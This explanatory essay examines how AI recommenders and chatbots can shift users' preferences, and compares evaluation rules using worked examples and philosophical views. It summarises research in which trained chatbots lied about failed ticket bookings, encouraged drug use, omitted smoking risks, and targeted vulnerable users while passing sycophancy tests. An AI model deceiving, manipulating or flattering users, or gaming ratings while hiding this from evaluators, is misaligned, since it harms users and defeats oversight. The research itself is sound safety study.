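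The *zero-one rule* assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. Applied to each of Bob's steps, it gives 1 point to the action he currently prefers and 0 to the other. Over H steps, never influencing natural Bob earns H points and always influencing him earns H − 1, so maximizing real-time reward means never influencing him, whatever the horizon. If Bob starts out influenced, maximizing real-time reward keeps him influenced. Under final reward, always influencing natural Bob and never influencing him earn the same total.

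Pettigrew rejects the rule because it makes values depend on what people happen to imagine. Someone who keeps imagining worse torments raises the utility of his lemon ice cream. The same weakness can remove natural Bob's protection. Suppose he thinks of a programme that he would value at 450 on his old scale but that the system can't show him. His scale now runs from −100 to 450, so the reward for doing nothing falls from 1 to 0.2 per step. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 0.6 and always influencing him earns 2, so the system converts him.

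Another approach is to find things that a person values equally before and after the change. Pettigrew takes it from Jacob Ross's work on comparing moral theories. Two such fixed points, with different values, would determine both the unit and the zero. Aneri might say that she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream exactly as much as she used to. But these don't provide the fixed points, because a complete outcome also includes her job, which she now values differently. Even "eating chocolate ice cream" has a new utility, because once she is an officer, she is certain that she will be eating it as one.

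Aneri can say that the difference in value between chocolate and vanilla hasn't changed, which fixes the unit but not the zero. Pettigrew shows that the unit is enough when the same selves exist whatever she chooses, but not when her choice determines which selves will exist. Likewise, the unit is enough for natural-shifts reward but not for real-time reward, because under real-time reward the system's policy determines which reward functions add their constants to the total.

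Pettigrew's own solution is to compare a change in value over time with a difference in value at one time. Write U_0 for a person's utilities before the change and U_1 for those after it. She might judge that

U_0(o_1) − U_0(o_2) = U_0(o_2) − U_1(o_2)

which means that outcome o_2 has lost as much value for her as once separated it from the better outcome o_1. Given U_0, this determines U_1(o_2). A second judgement of this kind, about another outcome, fixes the rest of the scale. He calls this the *matching intervals* solution, and considers it a reasonable demand because people only have to compare differences, without measuring the absolute strength of any desire.

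For Bob, the obvious interval to use is the 110 points between doing nothing and influence under R_N. Suppose influenced Bob judges that conspiracy content has risen by that much and that doing nothing has fallen by the same amount. Influence is then worth −100 + 110 = 10 points to him, and doing nothing is worth 10 − 110 = −100. Always influencing natural Bob now gives a total reward of 10H − 110, which is less than the 10H from doing nothing, so the system never converts him. The original numbers instead imply that he judges conspiracy content to have risen by 200 points, almost twice the interval.

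The method relies on someone who can remember his old values and compare them with his new ones. Influenced Bob can do this only after the conversion, and he may misremember how much he used to hate the videos. If he later returned to N, he might give a different answer. A system deciding whether to convert him could instead ask people who have already been converted, if their values changed the way his would.

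## Checking which evaluation rule a trained system follows

Engineers rarely choose between real-time, final and initial reward. They collect feedback, fit one reward function to it and train a program to score well on that function, treating the person's preferences as fixed. Each rating depends on the person's frame of mind at the time, so the fitted function is some R_θ, or a blend of several, even if nobody specified θ. To find out which rule the program follows, an engineer can trace where the feedback came from, compare how θ evolves with and without the program, vary the horizon, and see which rule's best policy matches the program's behaviour.

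### Whose feedback, and when

Carroll and colleagues match common training methods to evaluation rules mainly by asking when the person gives the feedback.

| Training method | When the feedback comes | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a recommender's clicks | At each step | Real-time |
| Chatbot training on the sum of a user's ratings for each reply | At each turn | Real-time |
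| Chatbot training on one rating for the whole conversation | After the last turn | Final |
| Standard RLHF, if a step is one token | After the whole reply | Final |
| Standard RLHF, if a step is one reply | After each reply | Myopic |
| Long-horizon training on a reward model fitted once | Before the run | Initial |

Each click reflects what the person wants at that moment, so training on the sum of clicks optimizes real-time reward. The example of initial reward is Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. Engineers fit a reward function to what Charlie wants today, then use it to train the chatbot on long simulated conversations. If Charlie now endorses an unhealthy habit of thought, the chatbot will encourage it, even if he would soon have begun to question it.

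Standard RLHF appears twice because the rule it follows depends on what counts as a step. If each token (a word or part of a word) is a step, the annotator's opinion can shift as she reads, and she scores every step by the opinion she holds at the end of the reply. This is final reward, and it favours replies that flatter her, sound authoritative or hide information. If each reply is a step, training maximises only the rating of the next reply, which is myopic reward. Both descriptions fit the same chatbot, which is rewarded for winning the annotator over by the end of a reply but not for making her more receptive to later ones.

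Chatbots are often trained on ratings from paid annotators rather than users. This gives a chatbot a direct incentive to influence the annotators, and the chatbot influences users in the same way only if the same tactics work on them.

Carroll and colleagues offer this mapping informally and under three idealised assumptions. First, the program's observations must be enough to reveal θ, as a long viewing history might be. Second, different people must change in the same way, which learning how θ moves also requires. Third, the training must cover the cases that arise in use. If these assumptions fail, the fitted function mixes different people and frames of mind, and the closest rule is privileged reward with a θ* that perhaps nobody holds.

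Suppose half of Bob's ratings come from N and half from I, and the program can't tell which are which. Doing nothing averages −45 points and influencing him averages 0, so the program influences Bob at every step. If fewer than about 35% of the ratings came from I, the program would leave him alone, which is the same threshold as with a hidden θ and one step left. Nobody chose the share of ratings from I by judging what is good for Bob, and it rises if the engineers collect more ratings after the program has begun to convert people.

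### Matching behaviour to a rule

The source of the feedback suggests a rule, but the trained program may not follow it. In a simulation, an engineer can compare the program's actions with the best policy under each rule. The table gives the best actions for Bob, which follow from the rules' definitions. Runs last three steps, except in the first column. In the third column, the engineer overrides the program's first action and influences Bob herself.

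| Rule | From N, one-step run | From N, first step | From N, second step after the override | From I, first step | From I, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Leave | Influence | Influence | Influence | Influence |
| Final | Influence | Influence | Influence | Influence | Influence |
| Initial | Leave | Leave | Leave | Influence | Influence |
| Natural-shifts | Leave | Leave | Leave | Influence | Leave |
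| Myopic | Leave | Leave | Influence | Influence | Influence |
| Privileged, θ* = N | Leave | Leave | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| Privileged, θ* = I | Influence | Influence | Influence | Influence | Influence |

If a program converts natural Bob in a three-step run but not in a one-step run, its behavior fits only real-time reward. Under natural-shifts reward, if Bob starts at I, the program influences him once and then stops influencing him, because without the program he would have been back at N by the second step.

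All five columns are the same for final reward and privileged reward with θ* = I. To separate them, the engineer can start Bob at N, force the program to do nothing for two steps and watch what it does on the third. Under final reward, the program leaves him alone, for a total of 30 points instead of −100, but under privileged reward with θ* = I, it still influences him. ParetoUD never influences Bob in the runs without an override, so those runs can't distinguish it from privileged reward with θ* = N.

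A real program may have learned a policy worse than the best one for its rule, in which case it may match no row. A difference in how θ evolves with and without the program is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the program influences people. For example, Derek's assistant changes him under initial reward, even though that rule doesn't reward the change itself.

### Finding the real horizon

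Comparing short and long runs helps only if the engineer knows how far ahead the training looks. A recommender can choose one item at a time and still not be myopic. Carroll and colleagues point to YouTube's 2016 system, which chose videos by predicted watch time for the whole session. If engineers repeatedly deploy such a system, record the sessions and retrain the predictor on them, each round estimates the long-term value of every action under the current policy and then improves the policy. This is a standard reinforcement learning method, and with accurate enough estimates it converges on the policy with the best long-term results.

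Bob's numbers show how this happens. Suppose a session lasts three steps and the first version of the program influences Bob only in occasional random trials, which supply data. Each new version simply picks the action with the highest predicted session total. When a trial influences natural Bob at the first step, the session earns −100 − 100 + 10 = −190 points, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. When he starts at I, influencing him at the first step earns 100 − 100 + 10 = 10, compared with −80 for leaving him alone. So the second version leaves natural Bob alone but keeps influencing him if he is already at I. With that version running, a trial on natural Bob earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the third version influences natural Bob too.

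Carroll and colleagues add that real users keep changing and that real recommenders also filter and reorder their suggestions, so nobody yet knows how strong this effect is in practice. Short training runs have the opposite problem, because a program trained on five-step runs can't discover a kind of influence that takes ten steps. Its good behaviour is therefore no evidence about a program trained on longer runs.

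### A simulated recommender

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared rules this way on simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction in degrees, starting near 130°. Users with tastes near 80° or 270° chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. At each step, users adjusted their tastes by trading off what they liked now against what they expected the recommender to offer.

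One recommender maximised engagement at the next step only, and another over the long run. A third also optimised for the long run, but its objective gave equal weight to engagement as scored by users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if a recommender had shown them random items.

| Tastes that score the run | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, combined objective |
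|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | **7.49** | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | **6.21** |
| With random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | **4.57** |

The plain long-horizon recommender moved users away from their initial tastes and gathered them in one region, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. These are certainly changes in preference, because the simulation defines what each user prefers. The scores also distinguish some of the rules. Lengthening the horizon raised the total under real-time reward and lowered it under initial and natural-shifts reward, as expected of a system that follows real-time reward.

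However, the researchers already knew the objective, and they built the environment so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift users' tastes. So the result supports the method of comparison more than any claim about real recommenders. The researchers also didn't score the runs by users' final tastes, so the numbers can't rule out final reward as the rule the system follows.

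### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The chatbot had already had safety training, but within a few rounds of collecting ratings and retraining it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings they tried. Three of these settings bear on different parts of θ.

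In the therapy setting, users arrived with a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. They gave the chatbot good ratings when it encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them. Because users already had the wish, this shows only that the chatbot got better ratings, not that it changed what they wanted.

In the booking setting, the chatbot's attempt to buy a ticket failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to claim success. The lie earned a good rating because the user rated the reply after reading it, when he believed he had a ticket. This fits final reward within a single reply. When the researchers used another model to filter lies out of the training data, the chatbot instead learned to try to talk users out of wanting to book, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

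In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because simulated users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and then rated its later replies more highly. Those later ratings would not affect the choices of a purely myopic system, but real-time and final reward would both favour the omission. These conversations lasted at most two turns. When the researchers allowed up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much, so the effect of a longer horizon remains unclear.

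The experiment had no real users, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue that the results matter even if only a few people give such ratings. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details in their conversations and behaved well with everyone else. So a program with no variable for θ can still infer the part of θ that affects its reward. The first of Carroll and colleagues' idealised assumptions requires this.

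Such targeting also makes influence hard to detect in averages. If a system moved 2% of its users by three points on a seven-point scale and left the rest alone, the average would move by only 0.06 points. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original. Its written reasoning would not have revealed the rule either. In a version trained with such users making up 10% of the total, the reasoning almost always described harmful replies as good for the user.

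A related problem affected real users in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company completed the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

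This account documents a change in the chatbot and favourable reactions from users, but it does not measure whether anyone's preferences or beliefs changed. Because the training combined several reward signals, it may also have combined several evaluation rules. In an earlier statement quoted by the blogger Willison, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That resembles a diagnosis of myopic reward. A longer horizon would help if users tired of flattery, but not if they came to want more of it.

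*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how users rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that could disempower them. The ratings were favourable, at least in the short term, so training on such ratings could reward disempowerment. However, the ratings don't show whether the conversations changed what users wanted.

### Changes in people over several weeks

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day for three weeks. Participants generally preferred to take such problems to friends and family rather than to a chatbot, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. This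 change in stated preference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The sycophantic group also reported less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 points compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. This resembles a change in θ, in which someone gives fewer points to the same events, but their conversations with friends could also have become worse.

The researchers set each chatbot's style with written instructions and did not train it on participants' reactions, so the experiment can't identify the rule a trained system follows. It does provide evidence about how θ changes. Participants rated the sycophantic conversations as more helpful throughout, so both real-time and myopic reward based on those ratings would favour sycophancy. In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with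 the sycophantic one.

Ratings and preferences can also change independently. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, only people who had asked for a chatbot rated its emotional support above a human's, but the others also shifted towards choosing chatbots. An engineer who looked only at the ratings would have missed the shift among the others.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a similar split in trials with 3,534 people. Over four weeks with chatbots that sought a relationship, users' enjoyment of the conversations diverged from their desire to continue them. An engineer who measures reward by return visits would therefore estimate a different R_θ from one who asks about enjoyment. Users' beliefs about whether AI is conscious also shifted, so the trials found changes in both preference and belief. The researchers again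 set the chatbots' behaviour themselves, so there was no trained rule to identify.

The closest evidence on a recommender already in use comes from X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Users who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable. The first result concerns priorities, and the second mixes values with beliefs about the investigations.

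Real-time reward could produce both a rise in engagement and a change in opinion, but so could a myopic system that promotes whatever gets clicks and gains nothing from the change in opinion. Telling the two apart would require varying the horizon of X's training, which an experiment on a finished algorithm can't do.

### No clean inaction baseline

In Bob's example, the inaction policy is easy to define. Each of these studies had to use a substitute, such as random recommendations, a neutral chatbot, a human partner or a chronological feed. A system can count as influential when compared with one substitute but not with another. Ibrahim and colleagues' main comparisons, for example, are with a neutral chatbot, so they measure the effect of sycophancy, not the effect of having a chatbot at all.

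In the simulated recommender study, the ideal baseline was a user who could see all the available content and fully control how her tastes developed. Since nobody can collect data from such a user, the researchers used random recommendations instead. Even these moved the simulated users' tastes towards the region opposite the one favoured by the myopic and long-horizon recommenders. The choice of baseline also affects the natural-shifts rule, because the rule's weights p_t(θ) come from the baseline.

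Switching a system off doesn't undo the changes it has already made to a person. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found little effect from turning the algorithm off, but according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, they couldn't determine whether it had already shaped users' views. On X, the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those activists after it was switched off, so the activists' posts could still appear in the chronological feed. If Bob's conversion were permanent, an experiment that began after it would find him at I with the system on or off, which would wrongly suggest that the system had no influence.

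### Ratings that nobody collected

Suppose Bob starts out natural and the system influences him at all three steps. Its log contains only the points he gave at the time, which add up to the real-time total. To calculate the total under initial reward, an engineer also needs natural Bob's ratings of the second and third steps. For final reward, she needs influenced Bob's rating of the first step.

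She could ask Bob to rate the same list of events before the system starts, during the run and at the end, and ask a control group the same questions. The survey should be separate from the system's training, or the system could gain by changing the answers. Even then, a higher rating might reflect a new preference, a false belief or a more generous use of the scale. Questions about facts, such as whether the ticket exists, can help identify false beliefs.

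Where surveys are impractical, an engineer has to infer θ from behaviour that the system affects. The simulated recommender study trained a model to do this from what users saw and chose, which required assuming a formula that links tastes to choices. The users' true tastes were known, so the estimates could be checked. The model estimated the plain long-horizon recommender's score at 1.28 by users' initial tastes, when the true score was −0.08, and at 2.05 by the tastes users would have developed with random items, when the true score was −1.09. On the sum of all three scores, the model still correctly ranked this recommender below the one with the combined objective. An engineer could therefore have used it to choose between the two, but it would have misled her about whether the plain one served users' initial tastes.

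## Whether the model can show which reward function should count

An engineer who knew every entry in Bob's table exactly would still have to choose an evaluation rule. She might try to justify her choice from the table. Bob starts at N and stays there if the system leaves him alone, so she might argue that R_N is his own reward function and R_I is an intrusion. Carroll and colleagues argue that this kind of reasoning can't work in general, because their story about the AI trainer has the same numbers as Bob's and many people would judge it differently.

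### Diana and the AI trainer

Diana is tired, and her AI personal trainer can either do nothing, which leaves her tired, or nudge her to exercise, which energises her by the next step. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and would object.

| | Bob | Diana |
|---|---|---|
| Reward parameter at the start | Natural | Tired |
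| Action that changes it | Show conspiracy content | Nudge her to exercise |
| Reward parameter after that action | Influenced | Energised |
| Points for that action, by the starting and the changed parameter | −100 and 100 | −100 and 100 |
| Points for doing nothing, by the starting and the changed parameter | 10 and −100 | 10 and −100 |

If we replace Bob's labels with Diana's, every transition probability and every reward stays the same, so a rule that uses only these numbers must treat the two people alike. Over three steps, maximizing real-time reward means converting Bob and nudging Diana, while maximizing initial reward means leaving both alone. The argument from Bob's starting point has the same limitation, because applied to Diana it implies that her tired self is her real self.

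Carroll and colleagues expect readers to side with natural Bob but also to feel some pull towards energised Diana, who may better represent her "higher self". If both judgements are correct, no rule based only on the formal structure can produce both.

Carroll and colleagues also state the argument in a stronger form. If one model starts at random in either story, they write, any utility U(ξ) must lead to wrong behaviour in at least one of them. This is true only if U can't depend on which story it is scoring. If the state records whether the person is Bob or Diana, an engineer can score Bob's steps by R_N and Diana's by the energised reward function. Carroll and colleagues agree that such tailored rules are easy to write for small examples. But the engineer has to supply the difference between the two people herself. On a social media feed, where any choice of content may influence someone's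 hobbies, travel plans or politics, she can't do this case by case and needs a general rule.

### Whether the two judgements hold

Carroll and colleagues adopt the two judgements only for the sake of argument. In their own assessment, nudging Diana is hard to judge and leaving her alone is roughly acceptable, because nudging her against her wishes may be paternalistic. By that milder standard, one structural rule could serve for both Bob and Diana. ParetoUD, for example, never influences either of them.

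We can rule this out only if we judge that leaving Diana on the couch is a mistake. A weaker judgement is enough if the rule is meant to tell us what a system may do as well as what it should do. Suppose we think only that nudging Diana is permissible and converting Bob is not. A system that does nothing violates neither judgement, but a structural rule for permissibility still fails because it must permit both actions or forbid both.

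One could also object that the two reward functions would have different values, since tired Diana may be only mildly reluctant while natural Bob abhors what the system would do to him. Carroll and colleagues reply that a learning technique could plausibly return the same or very similar values for both. Their reply is supported by the fact that a reward function can be rescaled without changing the choices it predicts. Suppose tired Diana gives rest 0 points and a nudge −2. Multiplying by 55 and adding 10 turns these into 10 and −100, but she would still choose rest. Her choices between rest and a nudge therefore can't show whether she is mildly reluctant or horrified.

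Diana's choices about other things might show which reward function should count. If tired Diana would pay 1 dollar to avoid the nudge and natural Bob would pay 1,000 to avoid the videos, a model that includes money has a different structure for each of them, so a structural rule could treat them differently. But Diana might instead be willing to pay 1,000 dollars to be left on the couch. Some readers would then want the trainer to leave her alone, which suggests that their original judgement assumed a mild objection. Readers who would still nudge her need a reason other than the amounts she and Bob would pay.

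Someone can also reject one of the two judgements. A person who cares only about how each moment feels to whoever lives through it may accept both conversions, and a person who puts autonomy first may reject both. Either position gives a consistent structural rule, but the same table is compatible with both, so neither person can have derived their rule from the table.

### Adding what the model leaves out

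One natural objection is that the model leaves out too much. If it matters that conspiracy videos deceive Bob and that Diana presumably signed up for a trainer, a good model should include those facts. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete specification, but they doubt that anyone could record everything morally relevant in practice.

Adding one such fact does separate the cases. Let the state record whether each step involves deception, and subtract w points for each step that does:

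U(ξ) = Σ_t R_{θ_t}[t] − w × (number of deceptive steps)

Suppose every conspiracy video deceives Bob and no nudge deceives Diana. Over three steps, always nudging Diana still earns 100 points, compared with 30 for leaving her alone, so the trainer nudges her. Always influencing Bob now earns 100 − 3w. The system still converts him at w = 20, where this is 40, but leaves him alone at w = 25, where it is 25. Over H steps, the system leaves natural Bob alone when w exceeds 90 − 200/H, so a weight of 90 is enough for any horizon.

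The engineer can't determine from the transition probabilities or the reward functions whether w should be 20 or 90, whether she should forbid deception altogether, or even whether she should record it. Recording the two people's shoe sizes would separate the cases equally well, and we reject that only because we already believe that deception matters and shoe size doesn't.

She might try to avoid choosing w by asking Bob how bad deception is. But natural Bob and influenced Bob will answer differently, because influenced Bob believes the videos. Suppose natural Bob subtracts w points for a deceptive step and influenced Bob subtracts nothing. Under real-time reward, the penalty now applies only at the first step. It has to exceed 70 points to protect Bob over three steps and 8,800 to protect him over a hundred. Someone still has to decide which Bob's opinion of deception counts.

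The same difficulty arises if the engineer moves Bob's beliefs out of θ and into the ordinary state. Carroll and colleagues point out that she would still want a rule that stops the system from gaining by making his beliefs worse. They suggest scoring each step as the person would score it with correct beliefs, which is a further choice about what should count.

Different additions can also conflict. Suppose Diana has agreed to nudges, but the trainer gets her off the couch by promising a ten-minute session that it knows will last forty. A rule based only on consent would allow this nudge, while a rule against deception would forbid it. An engineer who records both facts has to decide which takes priority. A richer model makes the engineer's reasons explicit and lets a system apply them consistently, but the engineer still has to supply them.

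### Stable tastes and changing circumstances

If Bob had only one reward function all along, there would be no need to choose which one should count. Stigler and Becker (1977) defend a general version of the view that he did in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes, broadly understood.

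Their main device is *consumption capital*, the skill and experience that a person accumulates by consuming something. People don't value an hour at a concert for itself. They use the hour to produce music appreciation, M, and the amount they produce depends on the time t they spend and on their music capital S:

M_j = M(t_j, S_j), where S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j)

Here j is the date, h is the function that turns past appreciation into capital, and E_j stands for education and other relevant skills. Someone who has heard a lot of good music gets more appreciation out of the next hour. He consumes more appreciation because he needs less time to produce a given amount of it, although his taste for it is unchanged.

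Harmful addiction has the opposite effect, so taking heroin for euphoria reduces a person's capacity to get euphoria from it later. Someone unwilling to accept much less euphoria takes more heroin as its effect weakens. The same theory explains why a new environment changes the young more than the old. Older people have more capital suited to the previous environment and fewer years to benefit from replacing it.

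Applied to Bob, the theory replaces θ with a stock of capital that is low at N and high at I. A single reward function then gives the four values in his table, depending on the stock and the action. This is the same construction as putting θ into the state. Stigler and Becker assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utility over time, but they add in a note that applying stable tastes consistently rules out discounting. The result is real-time reward. On this reading, converting Bob is an investment that gives up 100 points and brings a return from the third step, like the dull first hours of learning to enjoy opera. Natural Bob objects to the later steps, on this reading, because he is a beginner who can't yet produce the pleasure they involve.

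This gives a clear answer, but the theory's success doesn't show that the answer is good for Bob. Stigler and Becker recommend assuming stable tastes because the assumption leads to better explanations of behaviour, and they write that it can't be proved directly. In their model, an advertisement makes people believe, correctly or incorrectly, that a product gives them more of what they want. If a 10-dollar bracelet seems to provide two units of prestige instead of one, the price per unit of prestige falls from 10 dollars to 5, and demand changes. An economist can predict sales without knowing whether the belief is true, but an engineer needs to know this to decide whether influenced Bob's 100 points are a real benefit.

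They also have households make their own investments, and they argue that a heroin user who accurately foresees the consequences is better off than if someone had stopped him. But natural Bob doesn't choose to build up a taste for conspiracy videos, and he would refuse if the system asked him. The theory might account for this objection by adding truth or independence to what Bob wants. Someone would then have to decide whether the videos give him more truth, as influenced Bob believes, or less.

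### One informed standpoint

Views that defer to an ideal observer give a reason to treat Bob and Diana differently. Carroll and colleagues discuss the version the philosopher Roderick Firth published in 1952, in which the judge of what is good is an observer who knows everything and can picture all of it vividly. They also discuss Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which asks what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky's proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but the same reasoning can apply to one person.

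These views are attractive because people already correct themselves in this way. Someone who reaches for a glass of petrol thinking it is water doesn't want what is in the glass, and a friend who stops him respects what he wants. A fully informed Bob would know that the conspiracy theories are false, and a fully informed Diana would know how she feels after exercise and whether it is worth the effort. If he would reject the videos and she would welcome the nudge, both judgements are correct and follow from one principle, which uses facts about the world that the shared table omits.

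However, information may not be enough to settle what someone wants. Let g(θ) be the reward function that a person who now holds θ would have after learning everything relevant. If g(N) and g(I) are the same, it doesn't matter which Bob we start from. This is plausible where the disagreement depends on a factual error. But a fully informed observer also knows how much influenced Bob enjoys the videos and the company of other believers. The two Bobs may disagree about whether that enjoyment outweighs being wrong, even when they know the same facts, because the answer depends on their values.

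Derek, who wants to be a poet but would dislike the life, is a harder case. Suppose ambitious Derek and unhappy Derek both know exactly how unhappy he will be and how good the poems are. They may still disagree, with ambitious Derek putting achievement first and unhappy Derek happiness. Then g gives different results for the two, and someone has to decide which Derek to idealise. The condition that people should be closer to who they wish to be makes the dependence on this choice explicit, because the two may wish to be different people.

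Nobody can collect ratings from a fully informed observer either. The DR-MDP contains only reward parameters that the person could reach, and those of Firth's observer aren't among them. An engineer could approximate the observer's view by giving people relevant facts and time to think before they answer, but she would have to select the facts. Pettigrew rejects the broader idea that one true utility function lies behind a person's changing ones, partly because he finds its claim about the objectivity of value implausibly strong.

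### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew came to the problem when he was unsure about adopting a child. He expected that becoming a parent might change how much he valued time with a child compared with time with friends. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes a person facing such a decision as a collective of selves with different values. The weighted average in Aneri's case is based on the same idea, that a decision for one's whole life resembles a decision for a group. Each self has some claim to be counted because it lives part of the life, and giving any self no weight needs a justification.

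For Bob, let α be the weight of natural Bob, who exists at the start, and 1 − α the weight of the person he will be at the end. Each of them judges the whole run. If the system never influences Bob, he is natural at both times, and the average is 10H. If it always influences him, natural Bob gives the run −100H points and influenced Bob gives it 100H, for an average of

−100Hα + 100H(1 − α) = 100H(1 − 2α)

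This is greater than 10H if α is below 0.45. If the two Bobs' rewards are on a common scale, the system should therefore convert Bob only if natural Bob has less than 45% of the weight. The weighted average ranges from final reward, when α is 0, to initial reward, when α is 1.

Diana's numbers are the same, so her threshold is too. To leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, we have to give natural Bob more than 45% of the weight and tired Diana less than that. The weights then express our view of the two changes. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a similar argument by Baum and Slavkovik that aggregating the preferences of a group of people may only move the normative choices somewhere else. Pettigrew doesn't deny this, and he devotes the second half of his book to how a person should set the weights.

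Carroll and colleagues worry that a person who sets new weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans. In an example from Pettigrew that can illustrate this, Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He favours this now but knows that after retiring he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Suppose he always gives his present self 60% of the weight and his other self 40%, and each self gives 1 point to its preferred use and 0 to the other. Today signing up beats declining by 0.6 to 0.4, so he signs up. After retiring, he would favour cancelling by the same margin. In Pettigrew's example he can't cancel, so today's weights decide where the money goes for both selves.

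The utilities may also already include some of the weighing. Natural Bob gives −100 points to steps he would spend as a happy conspiracy theorist. If he has already considered how happy he would be, adding influenced Bob's opinion counts that happiness twice.

#### Desires that a person no longer has

Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to play in a band. She has now lost this wish completely and wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. She doesn't want to join the band now and may never want to again, so only her past selves' wishes could count in favour of joining. Pettigrew compares her with a person in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) who had always wanted to be a poet until he changed his mind.

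The case for counting past desires is that a life contains more than its latest stage. We carry out the wishes of the dead, although they no longer want anything, and many people would feel some loyalty to a project they had pursued for twenty years. The case against counting them is easiest to see in an example from the philosopher R. M. Hare, which Pettigrew also cites. A boy wants to be a train driver, but it is hard to believe that this gives the grown man even a weak reason to drive trains.

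The difference may lie partly in what the earlier self wanted. The boy probably wanted to drive trains assuming he would still want to. Natural Bob's wish has no such condition, since he doesn't want to see the videos even if he comes to believe them. This supports counting his objection after the conversion. But influenced Bob's wish is equally unconditional, because he wants to see the videos even if he stops believing them. The distinction therefore explains why we can ignore the boy's wish, but not which Bob's wish we should follow.

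Parfit also doubted that anyone can evaluate a whole life from outside time, because every evaluation comes from someone at a particular moment. His *present-aim theory* says a person should act on the aims he has now, and Carroll and colleagues match it to initial reward, perhaps with replanning. The *self-interest theory* says he should do what is best for him in the long run. They find no clear match for it, because "best" leaves open whose standard applies. Every rating an AI assistant learns from comes from Bob at N or Bob at I, even though the assistant doesn't have to live through Bob's life in order.

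### Preferences about preferences

A person can want to have different preferences. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He knows that spending time with his friend Gail would have that effect. An evening of jokes with her is a waste of time according to his present first-order preferences, but worthwhile according to his preference about those preferences.

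According to Carroll and colleagues, the economist David George (2001) bases a theory of welfare on such second-order preferences. Tired Diana may wish she wanted to exercise, while natural Bob surely doesn't wish he wanted conspiracy videos. If so, each person's own attitude to the change distinguishes the two cases, and nobody else has to decide which self is better.

The DR-MDP can't directly express a preference for becoming someone else, because R_θ(s, a, s′) scores only changes in the outside world. Such a preference appears only indirectly, when a policy that changes the person happens to score well. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting the reward functions also score changes from one θ to another. Natural Bob could then subtract points for the move from N to I, and tired Diana could add points for becoming energised, so their tables would differ.

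Second-order preferences can change too. George answers this objection by saying that most changes affect only first-order preferences, and that we can still assess welfare when second-order preferences change, as long as they don't change in step with first-order ones. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes usually keeps that wish while the craving grows, so the wish provides a stable standard for assessing his welfare.

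Bob's case may not meet this condition. A successful conversion probably leaves him glad to be a believer, so his second-order preference changes along with his first-order one. Appealing to a third-order preference repeats the problem. A system that is rewarded for second-order approval also has an incentive to produce it, so the standard is safest where the system can't influence that approval.

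### How the change came about

Other answers depend on how θ changed. Carroll and colleagues cite Nora Ammann's work on legitimate value change as part of an unresolved debate about which changes should have authority. On this view, we can respect someone's new values without asking whether they are better than the old ones, provided that the person acquired them in the right way. If Bob had become a conspiracy theorist by studying the evidence himself for years, we might think him wrong and still let him choose his own videos. The objection to the recommender is that it changed him against his will and for the sake of points.

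Kanwal and Tran give a reason to look at the process. They argue that if alignment means only satisfying people's expressed preferences, it can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that gains their compliance by shaping what they want. Influenced Bob, for example, is satisfied in both cases.

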